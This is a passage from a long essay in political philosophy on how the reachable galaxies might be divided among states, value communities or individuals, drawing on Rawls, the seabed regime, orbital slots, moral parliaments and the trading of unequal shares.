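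Rawls discusses two principles from Beitz's *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). One requires countries with plentiful natural resources to share them with countries that have few, even if the countries never trade. The other applies once they do trade. It takes Rawls's rule that inequalities within a society must benefit its worst-off members and extends it to the whole world. Pogge derived a similar global principle from Rawls's earlier work.

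Rawls replies that a country's success depends mainly on its political culture, so the uneven distribution of natural resources causes no difficulty. He also objects to transfers that never end, and would stop them once every people can run a decent government. In his example, two countries start equally rich, but one saves and industrializes while the other prefers a slower, pastoral life. Some decades later the first is twice as rich, and Rawls thinks it would be unacceptable to tax it to benefit the second. He reaches the same conclusion when one country falls behind because its women freely choose larger families.

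Beitz and Pogge could answer that a child in the pastoral country never voted for a slower life. But even if Rawls is right about these cases, both concern what countries do after an equal start. They don't show who should receive resources that nobody owns yet. His claim about political culture may also stop being true. Japan became rich with few natural resources because its people could work and trade. If machines do all the work and nearly all income goes to the owners of matter and energy, as Trammell and Patel expect, a good political culture will do little to make up for having no share of the resources of space.

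### Shares for India, the United States and Tuvalu

Suppose the 193 members of the United Nations divide the 20 billion reachable galaxies. In round figures, India has 1.46 billion people, the United States has 340 million and Tuvalu, a group of Pacific islands, has 10,000. Their yearly outputs are about $4.2 trillion, $31 trillion and $65 million, and the world's is $120 trillion. If each state then divided its share equally among its people, each person would get this many galaxies:

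| Division among states | India | United States | Tuvalu |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal shares per state | 0.07 | 0.3 | 10,400 |
| by population | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| by economic output | 0.5 | 15 | 1.1 |

If each state got an equal share, a Tuvaluan would get 146,000 times as much as an Indian. Shares proportional to economic output would give an American about 32 times as much as an Indian, and more if American companies led in AI before the division. Only dividing by population would give all three the same amount.

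Rawls's equality of peoples doesn't require equal shares per state. He expects larger peoples to contribute more to their joint organizations than smaller ones, and each to accept returns in proportion.

Equal shares per state also give countries a reason to split up. If one of *n* countries divides into *k*, its people together hold

$$\frac{k}{n+k-1}$$

of the total. India already has 28 federal states. If each became a separate country, Indians' part of the galaxies would rise from 0.5% to 12.7%, or from 0.07 to 1.7 galaxies per person. Every other country's share would fall from about 104 million galaxies to 91 million. This is the same trick as copying yourself before a head count, except that a government could do it with a map and a pen. Two countries that merged would lose a whole share.

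Existing states could refuse to recognize the new ones. But every new state would make their own shares smaller, so they would also have a reason to refuse a people with a good claim to independence. Limiting shares to states that exist on a set date would stop the splitting, but a date in 2010 would have excluded South Sudan, which became independent in 2011. Basing shares on population avoids these problems, because a country that splits only divides the share it already had.

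### The seabed

The closest working model is the deep seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea vests all rights to its minerals in "mankind as a whole" and forbids anyone to claim sovereignty over that seabed. The International Seabed Authority (ISA) acts on humanity's behalf, but its members are states, all of which sit in its Assembly. A Council of 36 negotiates the mining rules. Its seats go to different groups of states, including large importers and exporters of the minerals, the biggest investors in seabed mining, and developing countries with special interests (Tsioumanis, Davenport and Ovalle, 2026, *Summary of the Thirty-first Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority*).

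The ISA must share the income from mining fairly and give particular consideration to developing countries. Cooper's *A Framework for the Common Heritage Fund*, a consultant's report for the ISA, describes the formula that its Finance Committee has called a useful starting point. States get more if they have more people or lower incomes. Apart from a minimum and a maximum, the figures in Cooper's example closely fit

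$$s_i = c\,\frac{p_i}{y_i},$$

where *s*ᵢ is state *i*'s part of the money, *p*ᵢ is its part of the population, *y*ᵢ is its income per head and *c* is the same for every state. If the ISA had $250 million a year to share, some of the payments would be:

| State | Part of the population | Income per head | Yearly payment | Payment per head, if an equal division gives 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 20.51% | $1,916 | $40.8 million | 0.8 |
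| Bangladesh | 2.45% | $1,613 | $11.3 million | 1.8 |
| Nepal | 0.42% | $925 | $3.4 million | 3.3 |
| China | 21.23% | $9,320 | $17 million | 0.3 |
| Germany | 1.26% | $47,639 | $0.2 million | 0.06 |

A formula that starts from people can still favour some of them because of the size of their country. Indians are only slightly richer than Bangladeshis but would get less than half as much per head, because no state may receive more than 16.31% of the money. Without that ceiling, India would get roughly 28%. Small states, by contrast, gain from the minimum of $28,788. Singapore and Fiji would both receive that amount, although Singapore's income per head is ten times Fiji's. If Tuvalu also got the minimum, each Tuvaluan would receive nearly $3 and each Indian about 3 cents.

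Nobody has received any of this money, because commercial mining under the ISA hasn't begun. The ISA's members haven't agreed on the mining rules, and 46 countries want a moratorium or a pause. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026), the committee was still discussing in July whether to distribute the benefits directly or indirectly, and whether to set conditions on how states use them. One option is a Common Heritage Fund that would pay for training, research and similar projects. In Cooper's design, the formula would only cap how much each state could apply for.

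The sums would be small in any case. Cooper cites estimates that one mine might pay the ISA $90 million to $105 million a year, or just over one cent per living person. The ISA would first have to deduct its own costs and compensation for developing countries whose mines on land lose business.

So far, member states have paid into the International Seabed Authority (ISA) rather than received income from it. Holders of exploration rights have benefited most. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) reports that the ISA has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors.

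The United States never joined the Convention. It has now created its own permit process for American companies to mine the international seabed, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). The ISA's secretary-general has warned that such unilateral action would violate international law. This weakens the practical case for states as holders of shares, because the states best able to defend a claim are also best able to ignore the claims of others.

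### Radio frequencies and orbital slots

States also divide the positions in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. Satellites that are too close together interfere with each other if they use the same frequencies. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, registers most positions and frequencies to countries in the order they apply, which helped the countries that could launch satellites first. In some frequency bands, it instead reserves at least one position for every country.

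In a talk that the Foresight Institute summarized, James Bennett calls the ITU's division of radio bands a terrible way to divide a commons. Giving each entity one slot leaves small nations with large amounts of bandwidth to sell. For Bennett, this shows how hard it is to decide "who counts as equal".

Tonga, with about 100,000 people, profited from the system of registering claims to orbital positions. In the late 1980s it applied for 16 positions, far more than it could use, and kept some after other countries and satellite operators objected. Tongasat, a company whose main owners included the king's daughter, leased them out on the country's behalf, and ordinary Tongans had no personal claim to the rent.

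The philosopher James Schwartz would model space mining on orbital slots, with states holding transferable mining rights. Ternier, in *Governing the Commons Beyond Earth*, prefers the seabed model because Schwartz's plan could strengthen national appropriation of resources that belong to all humanity. Her objection is fair. The ISA's system stops countries from owning the mine, but its direct payments would also go to states, so each government would still control its share of the money.

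### Shares held in trust by states

States could instead hold shares in trust. Each might receive 2.4 galaxies per citizen on condition that it used them for its citizens' benefit. This would keep most of the practical advantages of states and remove the gap between India and Tuvalu. But it would work only if citizens could make their state keep to the terms of the trust.

Cooper notes that if the ISA paid states directly, most of the risk of misuse would lie with the recipient states, and their domestic politics would have to keep that risk in check. People who live under dictatorships can't hold their government to account when criticizing it is a crime. If states received shares of space in proportion to their populations, North Korea's government would get about 63 million galaxies for its 26 million people.

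A large national share would also make a government more worth seizing, as Pogge has argued about oil and minerals. Other countries let whoever controls a state sell its resources, which gives people a reason to take power by force and the money to keep it.

Rawls wouldn't accept a dictator as a people's agent, because even the non-liberal governments he tolerates must respect human rights and consult their citizens. But if a treaty excluded such governments, the people who already had the worst rulers would also lose their shares. An independent trustee could hold the shares until the government met certain conditions. Someone would have to judge which governments qualified, and powerful states might use that process to withhold their rivals' shares.

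Stateless people have no government to hold a share for them. The UN refugee agency counts about 4.4 million of them, and the true number is probably higher. If everyone received an equal share, theirs would total about 11 million galaxies. If each state's share depended on its number of residents, a state could count its stateless residents to claim more galaxies, then exclude them when it used those galaxies.

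The same could happen to migrants. About nine in ten residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreigners. If the country received galaxies for all its residents but used them only for its citizens, each citizen would have about ten times an equal share. Counting only citizens would avoid this, but an Indian who had worked in Dubai for thirty years would depend on India's government for her share. A refugee's share would go to the government she fled. If the division were repeated, governments would also have a reason to stop people from leaving.

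Giving each person a direct claim would solve several of these problems. An international register would record each person's share, and people would keep their shares if they moved abroad or lost their nationality. States would still negotiate the treaty and help enforce it. They could also manage shares for citizens who asked them to, so people who wanted to keep their galaxies wild could pool their shares, and those who disagreed could take theirs elsewhere.

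A dictator could still force people to sign their shares over, much as guardians took money from the Osage. The register's operators could refuse transfers from countries where people can't freely say no, but they couldn't let those people use their galaxies. Their claims would at least survive the regime, and anyone who escaped would have something to live on.

The registrar would also need to establish who exists. Hundreds of millions of people have no official proof of identity, and a government that persecutes a minority may refuse to issue it to them. The registrar would have to accept other evidence, such as statements from neighbours or records kept by aid agencies, and let people who were missed claim later. Such a system would not be worth running to pay each person one cent a year from a seabed mine, but it could easily be worth the cost if each person's share were 2.4 galaxies.

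## Communities of shared values as holders of shares

Shares could also go to value communities, which are groups that share values or a way of life rather than a territory. Examples include churches, speakers of a language, and people around the world who want the stars left wild. If the point of dividing the cosmic endowment is to let people pursue different values, it seems natural to give the shares to the groups that hold those values. States are a poor substitute because most contain people of many faiths, and most large faiths have members in many states.

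### Goods that exist only in common

Unlike a galaxy, which one person can own, a congregation or a living language exists only while people take part in it together. Philosophers call these participatory goods. Some conclude that no individual can have a right to such a good, so the right must belong to a group.

*Group Rights, Participatory Goods, and Language Policy* argues that groups as well as individuals should hold rights to participatory goods. It distinguishes actions that such a good needs in order to exist from actions that merely add to it. Suppose a form of worship needs ten people. If only ten take part, the claim to keep it going plausibly belongs to all of them together, but if a hundred take part, one more person who wants to join seems to have an ordinary individual claim.

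Group ownership of a galaxy makes more sense when what the members value depends on their whole environment. If they want a world where everyone rests on the same day, for example, a single owner who refuses can spoil it for the rest. Needing several people for an activity isn't enough to show that the group should own the galaxy, just as a choir needs several singers but can meet in a room that one of them owns.

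It also matters who holds a group's right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*, some defenders of group rights see the group as a moral entity in its own right, while others think its members hold the right jointly. Suppose a church has a million galaxies and nine tenths of its members leave. If the church itself holds the galaxies, the remaining tenth controls all of them, but if the members hold them jointly, those who left can at least argue that they should keep some.

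### Who draws the boundaries

Many liberal defenders of group rights define a group as a collection of individuals with a shared interest. *Group rights and shared interests* points out that this definition gives stamp collectors the same standing as nations. If shares of space were given to groups defined this way, stamp collectors could apply for galaxies. A stricter rule might require values that shape a whole life, but someone would have to judge whether a new religion is sincere, or whether two churches that denounce each other are one. Whoever made those decisions would control billions of galaxies, and governments have often refused to recognize faiths they disliked.

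Letting communities decide who their members are would be no better. A church would have a reason to claim everyone it had ever baptized before the count, and its leaders could later expel the members they disagreed with while keeping the galaxies allotted for them.

People could instead declare their own membership, but many belong to several communities. A Welsh-speaking Methodist who wants the stars left wild belongs to three. If members count fully in every community they join, people can gain influence by joining more of them. A fairer rule would give each person one unit of weight to divide among communities as they like. The Methodist might give half to her church and a quarter to each of the other two.

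### How much each group gets

Suppose the world has 100 people in three communities. Sixty are Settlers, who want the galaxies full of people. Thirty are Pilgrims, who want to turn them into places of worship. Ten are Protectors, who want no animal to suffer anywhere.

Giving each community a third treats their values equally, but each Protector then has six times as much as each Settler. Equal shares per community also reward splitting, as equal shares per state do. If the Settlers divided into six communities of ten, they would together have 75%, although nobody's values had changed. The Pilgrims could respond by splitting into three. Every community would then have ten members, and the three groups would hold 60%, 30% and 10%, the same shares as under weighting by members.

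A compromise between the two has the same fault. If weight grows with the square root of membership, the communities get 47%, 33% and 19%, but the Settlers can raise their part to 69% by splitting into six. To remove every reason to split or merge, the weight *w* of a community must satisfy

$$w(m+n) = w(m) + w(n)$$

for any two groups with *m* and *n* members. Only weights proportional to membership do that. A rule that gives small communities extra weight must therefore also have someone who can tell a real community from a fragment of a large one.

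One reason to weight communities by strength of conviction is that Protectors may care far more about animals than Settlers care about having a few more planets. Suppose everyone rates their conviction from 1 to 10, and a community's weight is the sum of its members' ratings. If everyone answered honestly, each Settler would say 2, each Pilgrim 5 and each Protector 10.

| Weighting | Settlers | Pilgrims | Protectors |
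|---|---|---|---|
| equal per community | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| equal per community, after the Settlers split into six | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| by members, with or without the split | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| by conviction, if everyone is honest | 32% | 41% | 27% |
| by conviction, if the Pilgrims all say 10 | 23% | 58% | 19% |
| by conviction, if everyone says 10 | 60% | 30% | 10% |

The Pilgrims gain at everyone else's expense by exaggerating, so the Settlers have a reason to exaggerate too. If everyone exaggerates, the ratings contain no information and the result is the same as weighting by number of members. Without an upper limit on ratings, the result would be worse, since whichever group gave the largest number would win. Conviction is more believable when people have to give something up for it, as when they spent a fixed budget of tokens in the auction.

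### The moral parliament

The moral parliament, a method philosophers designed for individuals, combines fixed weights with bargaining. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right can imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. Bostrom (2009) offered this as a kind of metaphor that seemed roughly right. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) develops it in more detail. In a parliament of communities, each community would have delegates in proportion to its number of members.

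Their preferred rule is proportional chances voting. The delegates first negotiate, and can trade votes or propose new options. They then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. Even ten votes give an option some chance of winning, whereas under majority voting the Settlers would win every time and could ignore everyone else.

Suppose the Settlers' own plan includes animal farms. It is worth 100 points to them and nothing to the Protectors, who would rather leave every galaxy empty. Empty galaxies are worth 100 to the Protectors and nothing to the Settlers. Someone then proposes settling the galaxies without any animals. That is worth 90 to the Settlers and 50 to the Protectors, who doubt that the ban would last. The Pilgrims vote for their own plan in either case, so we can leave it out of the comparison:

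| | Chance of winning | Expected points for Settlers | Expected points for Protectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| each votes for its own plan | 60% and 10% | 60 | 10 |
| both vote for the compromise | 70% | 63 | 35 |

Both sides gain, so the Settlers have a reason to give up their farms even though they outnumber the Protectors six to one.

The method also avoids two problems with weighting. Dividing a theory into several similar ones doesn't increase its influence, because Newberry and Ord let delegates vote as individuals, so 90 delegates have the same power whether they all represent one theory or nine represent each of ten similar ones. There is also little to gain from exaggerating the stakes, because a theory that treats everything as extremely important doesn't get more delegates. Its delegates can only save their bargaining power for the decisions that matter most under the theory.

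A real lottery would still leave a 10% chance that all the galaxies stayed empty, against everyone else's wishes, if the Protectors refused to compromise. Newberry and Ord avoid this by having their imaginary delegates believe that a lottery will decide, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. This wouldn't work with real communities, because they would notice the deception.

The order of votes can matter too. Suppose three communities of equal size rank the uses of a galaxy as follows:

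- settlement, then worship, then leaving it empty
- worship, then leaving it empty, then settlement
- leaving it empty, then settlement, then worship

Two of the three prefer settlement to worship, two prefer worship to emptiness, and two prefer emptiness to settlement. If they first choose between settlement and worship, and then between the winner and emptiness, the galaxy stays empty. If they first choose between worship and emptiness, and then between the winner and settlement, they settle it. Whoever sets the order of the choices can therefore choose the outcome. Newberry and Ord say that combining all decisions into one would remove this problem but make the decision hopelessly complicated.

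Dividing the galaxies avoids both difficulties. The Settlers get 60% of the galaxies instead of a 60% chance of deciding everything. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* proposes a similar division for individuals, in which each moral theory is assigned part of a person's resources and determines how that part is used. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) defend a related approach based on bargaining, and note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way.

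But a division gives the Protectors no say over what happens in the other 90% of the galaxies. They could offer the Settlers the same deal as before, though they might have to negotiate with each of the many owners separately. So a parliament seems better for the few rules that everyone must follow, such as a ban on torture, while a division is better for most other choices.

### Pooling individual shares

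If a community's share should depend on how many members it has, and people should choose their own communities, it may be simpler to give shares to individuals and let them pool what they receive. Nobody would have to decide what counts as a religion. Someone who belonged to several communities, or who wasn't sure which was right, could put part of her share into each. Even small groups would have plenty, since 500 speakers of a dying language, at 2.4 galaxies each, would have about 1,200 galaxies.

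Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, warn that very fragmented ownership makes bargains hard to reach and lets one owner hold up everyone else's plans. They prefer clear, individual property rights in medium-sized bundles, even if the bundles go to whoever arrives first. People could create such bundles without a race by pooling their claims, especially if they did so before particular galaxies were assigned. The community could then choose neighbouring galaxies, with no outsider owning one in the middle.

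People may hesitate to join a pool that could turn out too small to support the life they want. Conditional pledges would help. A thousand people could each pledge their share on the condition that the other 999 do the same, and keep it otherwise.

Pooling shares is hardest to defend when the shares belong to children. If parents control a child's share, they will probably put it into their own community, and by the time the child is old enough to object, the probes may have left. A trustee could hold the share until the child grows up, and the delay would put almost no galaxies out of reach. But this protects only children who have shares. A child born in a galaxy that a strict sect has settled may have no share of her own and no neighbouring society within reach.

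Pooling shares also creates a problem for dissenters. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), a Hutterite colony in Canada, a religious community that owned everything in common, had expelled members for joining another church, and they sued for part of its assets. They had agreed to give up individual property, and the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against them. If a pool of galaxies had the same terms, leaving it would mean losing everything. If members could take their full share with them at any time, the pool might collapse whenever people quarrelled, and nobody could divide a shared project such as a temple spanning a galaxy. It might be best to let people withdraw freely until launch, and after that to guarantee a smaller amount to anyone who leaves, from a reserve near where they live.

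A legal right to withdraw may not help someone much if her family would never speak to her again if she left. Letting people choose in secret would reduce the pressure. It would also help members of a persecuted faith, who couldn't safely put their names on a list.

Some communities can't organize. An uncontacted tribe doesn't know there is anything to claim, and the last speakers of a language may be old, poor and scattered. Under individual shares, each of these people still has a claim, but nobody represents the way of life they have in common. A trustee could keep their shares together until they can decide for themselves. But outsiders would have to choose the trustee, which again raises the question of who decides a community's boundaries, and these people are the least able to answer it.

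### Present or idealized values

A community's members agree now, but their idealized values might differ. Suppose that on reflection 20 Settlers would become Pilgrims and 10 would become Protectors, while 10 Pilgrims would become Protectors. The Settlers would shrink from 60 members to 30, the Pilgrims would grow from 30 to 40, and the Protectors would grow from 10 to 30. Dividing shares by present values would therefore give the Settlers twice as much as dividing them by idealized values. But if idealized values determined the division, the shares of half of today's Settlers would go to causes they currently reject.

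People's current membership in a community may also be a poor guide to what they care about. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, thinks moral values are largely a status game, and that people rarely admit this because talking about status tends to lower their own. Someone might support a cause mainly to impress friends and lose interest when those friends do. Dai also thinks people would need a breakthrough in understanding how to reflect properly on such questions, and that it would have to be convincing enough for everyone to accept.

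Coherent extrapolated volition, the plan to have an AI act on people's idealized wishes, faces the same difficulty. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one participant reported a common objection that after thinking for a thousand years, you might want things you would now find alien. He tentatively suggested asking what that future self would do if it were trying to help you as you are now, and acting only where many simulated versions agreed. This keeps the AI's actions closer to present values, but it may leave a lot undecided if the versions often disagree.

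Individual shares make the choice less urgent, because people can move their share when they change their mind. A Settler who becomes a Pilgrim takes her 2.4 galaxies with her, and no AI has to predict the change. She can't move them after the launch, so people would need time to reflect, and the willingness to use it, before committing distant galaxies.

### Would believers fix their faith for good?

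Some communities might prefer to make sure they never change their minds. *AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026, started an argument about this because it gives everyone a claim to part of space. The forum user UmamiCuboid doubted that it was wise to hand large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and secular fanatics, and mentioned that about a quarter of the world is Muslim. That figure includes ordinary believers as well as zealots, so it is little help in estimating the size of the problem.

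A defender of the plan replied that it bans slavery and torture and could add a right to leave. He argued that people used to fight wars over religion often, and that agreeing to tolerate each other has worked better than most other deals. He would also be surprised if dogmatic settlers kept the same beliefs for more than a couple of thousand years.

UmamiCuboid credits Dai with raising the possibility that AI could stop such change. Believers might tell their AIs to keep them faithful, partly to prove their loyalty to one another. The defender expected some people to do this, but only those with an unusual combination of religious orthodoxy and strategic thinking about superintelligence, and he expected them to control a small part of space. He thought even they would probably create something beautiful over a billion years. The reply was that people don't need to think strategically to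 do this. Once an AI assistant can keep people faithful, someone among billions of believers will ask it to, and others will copy them so as not to seem less devout. UmamiCuboid expects this to be the normal outcome among fundamentalists, whose communities often teach them to avoid any situation in which they might question their faith.

A simple model supports part of each view. Suppose that in every generation 10% of a community's ordinary believers leave the faith and 1% fix it permanently, for themselves and their descendants, while the total number of descendants stays the same. After 50 generations, or about 1,250 years, only 9% of the original community's descendants have a fixed faith, a small part, as the defender expected. But almost everyone else has left, so about 97% of the remaining believers can't change their minds. The community then looks much more dogmatic than it was at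 the start, and it won't become less so over time.

Goldstein and Salib argue that moral progress should win in the end if isolation puts a group at a disadvantage and open debate tends to favour the truth. A prophet who retreats to the desert to avoid unwelcome truths may die there without followers, while one who preaches to strangers risks being persuaded by them. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that their argument depends on the first condition. A guaranteed share of the galaxies removes most of the disadvantage of isolation, because a sect with its own stars doesn't need converts, trade or allies to survive. An AI could also let the sect's missionaries argue with outsiders while making sure that they never lost their faith.

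The defender suggested a general rule against permanent commitments by people who don't know what they are giving up. That seems reasonable for adults, although a fundamentalist could hear all the alternatives and still choose to make her faith permanent. Letting her make her children's faith permanent is much harder to justify. UmamiCuboid made a similar point about Afghanistan, where leaving the country alone after American troops withdrew was terrible for its women. Tolerance between communities doesn't protect the people inside them. A ban on making anyone else's beliefs permanent would protect them better, but the AIs that settle each galaxy would have to enforce it, and someone would have to explain to them how making a child's faith permanent differs from giving her a religious upbringing.

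## Whether unequal shares matter when the smallest is vast

People who disagree about who should hold shares can still expect every holder to be immensely rich. If the person with the smallest share owns a whole planet, they may have nothing to complain about. Some writers think such a person should stop worrying about who owns more. Others think that person would miss out on almost all of the life they could have had.

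### A moon in someone else's galaxy

Alexander's joke about owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies is part of a serious argument. His January 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten addresses well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear that advanced AI will trap them in a "permanent underclass" below the true oligarchs. Alexander thinks they would be fine even if a few owners captured everything. He thinks it would be a waste to spend the last years before superintelligence trying to get a moon 20% bigger than their neighbours', and would rather they did something future historians might admire. His model is St Veronica, who gave Jesus a cloth to wipe his face and is now far more famous than the richest olive merchant in the Jerusalem of her day.

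Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* calculates that if the economy grows a hundredfold, $25,000 in the stock market becomes $2.5 million. People with no savings could then stay as well off as they are today if charity and government together redistributed 1% of all wealth. After millionfold growth, 0.0001% would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government. Dividing 0.0001% of the reachable galaxies equally would give each living person about 240,000 stars.

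This argument is convincing about comfort, as long as the gifts or taxes arrive and keep arriving. Alexander concedes that people in the first industries to be automated may have a very bad time before the economy has grown enough to help them. He thinks real oligarchs would have some options nobody else has, but he doubts that going from a six-digit to an eight-digit fortune before superintelligence would bring much more than pride.

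### A thousand times the years

In July 2026 a critic of AI 2040's epilogue, in which rich people can buy up other people's galaxies, argued that the real loss is life, not luxury. A mind that runs on a computer uses energy for every year of experience. If its owner has usable energy *E*, and each year of experience takes energy *e*, the mind can live for

$$T = \frac{E}{e}$$

years. A thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times the usable energy of one, so their owner could live about a thousand times as long. On this view, unequal shares are unequal lifespans.

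Arbital estimates that one star could run 10²⁵ lives at once. At that rate, ten billion years of its light would supply 10³⁵ years of experience, and a galaxy of 100 billion such stars would supply 10⁴⁶. The owner of a thousand such galaxies could have 10⁴⁹ years, so someone who owns only one would miss out on 999 years for every year she lives.

The formula gives only the longest life each owner's energy could support. If the richer owner expands his mind until each year of experience takes a thousand times as much energy, he will live no longer than an ordinary person with one galaxy. The later years may also be worth less than the earlier ones. A mind with limited memory would have to forget almost everything. A mind that kept growing to remember more might end up with so little in common with the original owner that the extra years would benefit someone else.

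A defender of the argument can reply that a person only needs to want another year as the last one approaches, not to want 10⁴⁶ years in advance. Most healthy eighty-year-olds feel that way, although they've already lived far longer than most people in history.

### Satiable and linear values

Alexander later wrote that powerful AI would create "a massive surplus that can satisfy everyone". Whether any surplus could do that depends on what people want. Satiable values are nearly satisfied by a small amount of resources, while linear values gain as much from each further unit as from the first. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers several formulas for how much someone values an amount *x*. If *x* is a number of stars and a galaxy has 100 billion of them, the formulas give:

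| Value of *x* stars | One galaxy | A thousand galaxies | Chance of a thousand galaxies, or else nothing, that is as good as one for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(*x*, 1) | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| ln(1 + *x*) | 25.3 | 32.2 | 79% |
| √*x* | 316,000 | 10 million | 3.2% |
| *x* | 100 billion | 100 trillion | 0.1% |

In the first row, one star is enough and more make no difference. In the second row, the logarithm keeps rising, but at this scale a tenfold increase adds only 2.3 points, so one galaxy gets most of the score that a thousand galaxies get. In the last row, the owner of one galaxy has a thousandth of what the owner of a thousand has.

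The last column gives a way to test which formula fits a person. Someone with linear values would trade a guaranteed galaxy for a 1% chance of a thousand, even if losing left them with nothing. Most people would probably refuse that bet, and many would refuse even a 50% chance. This suggests that people's preferences for their own lives are closer to logarithmic, which supports Alexander.

But people also want things for the world, and even a weak linear want can dominate once someone is rich enough. Suppose a woman values *x* stars for her own use and *y* stars for creating happy lives elsewhere according to

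$$u = \ln(1+x) + \frac{y}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

The first star she spends on herself matters far more to her than the first star she spends on others. Once she has spent about a million stars on herself, another adds less than one spent on her cause, so she gives the cause the rest. With one galaxy she gets about 100,000 points, of which only 14 come from her own life. With a thousand galaxies she gets about 100 million, so they are about a thousand times as good to her as one galaxy, even though her personal wants are satiable.

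Linear wants needn't be generous. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the examples of a person who finds 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, one who collects galaxies for their own sake, and one who wants ever more shrines to their own image. It also estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion and could earn $800 billion a year from it, but give away only around $50 billion, or 6% of that income. Forethought takes this as weak evidence that people won't become much more generous as they grow richer. The giving figures are even weaker evidence that people's wants for themselves are linear, since rich people reinvest much of the rest without enjoying it.

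### Which objections survive abundance

People object to inequality for at least four reasons. It can make life worse for those with less, lower their status, put them in other people's power, or let a few people's values shape most of the universe. Making everyone rich answers only some of these objections.

The first objection, about welfare, largely disappears if people's wants are satiable. If welfare instead rises in proportion to resources, the person with less still loses a great deal, but sharing equally doesn't increase the total. Suppose two people have 1,001 galaxies between them. They can live for the same total number of years whether they share equally or one has 1,000 galaxies and the other has one. Under the logarithmic formula, an equal division would raise their combined score from 57.6 to 63.1. So the lifespan argument can't rest on total welfare. It also needs the premise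 that the person with one galaxy had as good a claim to those years as the person with a thousand, which is the original argument for equal shares.

Status depends on rank, so making everyone richer doesn't give everyone more of it. Alexander grants that people might resent a neighbour's permanently bigger moon, but he replies that wealth is only one source of status, and that Malala Yousafzai, Dolly Parton and Jeff Bezos each have a different kind. That helps people who can do well at something else, but some owners may care only about outdoing a rival. Forethought imagines people who want more galaxy-sized art installations than their rival has. If both build more, neither gets ahead, however much they own. Equal shares would make such a contest more even but wouldn't end it.

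Power also depends on the relative size of people's shares. A person with a galaxy could be at the mercy of someone with a thousand, just as a rich person today can be at the mercy of a government. Distance would protect a galaxy if defence is easier than attack in space, but it wouldn't protect a moon inside someone else's galaxy, because the galaxy's owner could control everything around it. Alexander takes oligarchy seriously as a threat to democracy and freedom, and urges people to fight it. He only disagrees that it should make well-off people worry about being poor.

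The gap in power between people could be widest before anyone owns a galaxy. AI Futures Project's *Plan A* warns that even if companies align their AIs, a tiny group or a single person might control the world's only superintelligences for some months. It would then matter very little whether someone else had $25,000 or $25 million.

The last objection is that unequal shares can matter even to people who are neither poor nor afraid, because they may care how the rest of space is used. Suppose a few owners fill 99% of the galaxies with monuments to themselves. Someone who wanted those galaxies to hold happy people, or to stay wild, has lost nearly everything she wanted for them, even if her own life is perfect. More personal comfort wouldn't make up for this, though she might be able to buy some of what she wants from the owners.

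### Near stars for distant galaxies

People who want different things can often both gain by trading. Suppose there are 1,000 stars near Earth and ten distant galaxies of 100 billion stars each. Nora wants a good life near Earth, so she values *n* nearby stars at ln(1 + *n*) and the distant galaxies at zero. Hugh wants there to be as many minds as possible and doesn't care where they live, so he values every star at one point. Each starts with half of everything. Nora then swaps her five galaxies for Hugh's 500 nearby stars.

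| | Nora's nearby stars | Nora's points | Hugh's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the swap | 500 | 6.2 | 500 billion |
| after the swap | 1,000 | 6.9 | 1 trillion |

Hugh now has all the galaxies, so the division looks extremely unequal when measured in stars. Yet both parties to the trade prefer it to equal shares. A ban on selling shares might protect people from bad bargains, but it would also prevent this trade.

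Ord's *Moral Trade* describes exchanges after which people with different moral views each think that the world is a better place, or that they have met their obligations better. Hugh could see the swap that way, even though Nora only wants a nicer home. *Convergence and Compromise* applies this idea to whole groups. If people with ordinary ideas of a good life take the Milky Way and people who want the greatest total happiness take every other galaxy, each group could get nearly the best future it can imagine. This might work even if one group is much smaller.

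Trade can therefore fix some very bad starting divisions. If Nora owned everything except one nearby star, Hugh could offer her that star for all ten galaxies. She would gain slightly, and he would go from one star to a trillion. But trade can't help Nora if Hugh starts with everything, because she has nothing to offer him. She would depend on him choosing to give her the 1,000 nearby stars, which make up only a billionth of his total.

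The terms of a swap are also hard to predict. Starting from equal shares, Nora would give up all five galaxies for one more nearby star, while Hugh would give up all 500 of his nearby stars for just over 500 distant ones. Any exchange rate between those extremes leaves both better off, so a skilled or powerful bargainer could take most of the gain.

When people bargain also matters. Forethought points out that people who bargain now might settle for goods that meet their present needs, but once they are very rich, only their linear wants remain. If Nora traded her galaxies for a comfortable life today, she might regret it once comfort was cheap and she had a cause of her own.

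People can also trade because they have different attitudes to risk. Aliens may already occupy some distant galaxies, and nobody can be sure which. Someone with linear values would swap one galaxy that is certainly empty for three that each have an even chance of being empty. Someone with logarithmic values would refuse, because they would have a one-in-eight chance of ending up with nothing. Forethought expects people with satiable values to trade away most of their resources for this reason.

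### When both sides want everything

Trade recovers much less when everyone's values are linear. Suppose Sam wants only freedom and Priya wants only bliss, and each owns one galaxy. If they fill both galaxies with a mixed society that each considers 90% as good as one devoted solely to their own aim, each gets 1.8 galaxies' worth of what they want instead of 1. Even a perfect mixture could only double what they started with. A hundredfold gain would require a single kind of society that suited a hundred different views almost perfectly.

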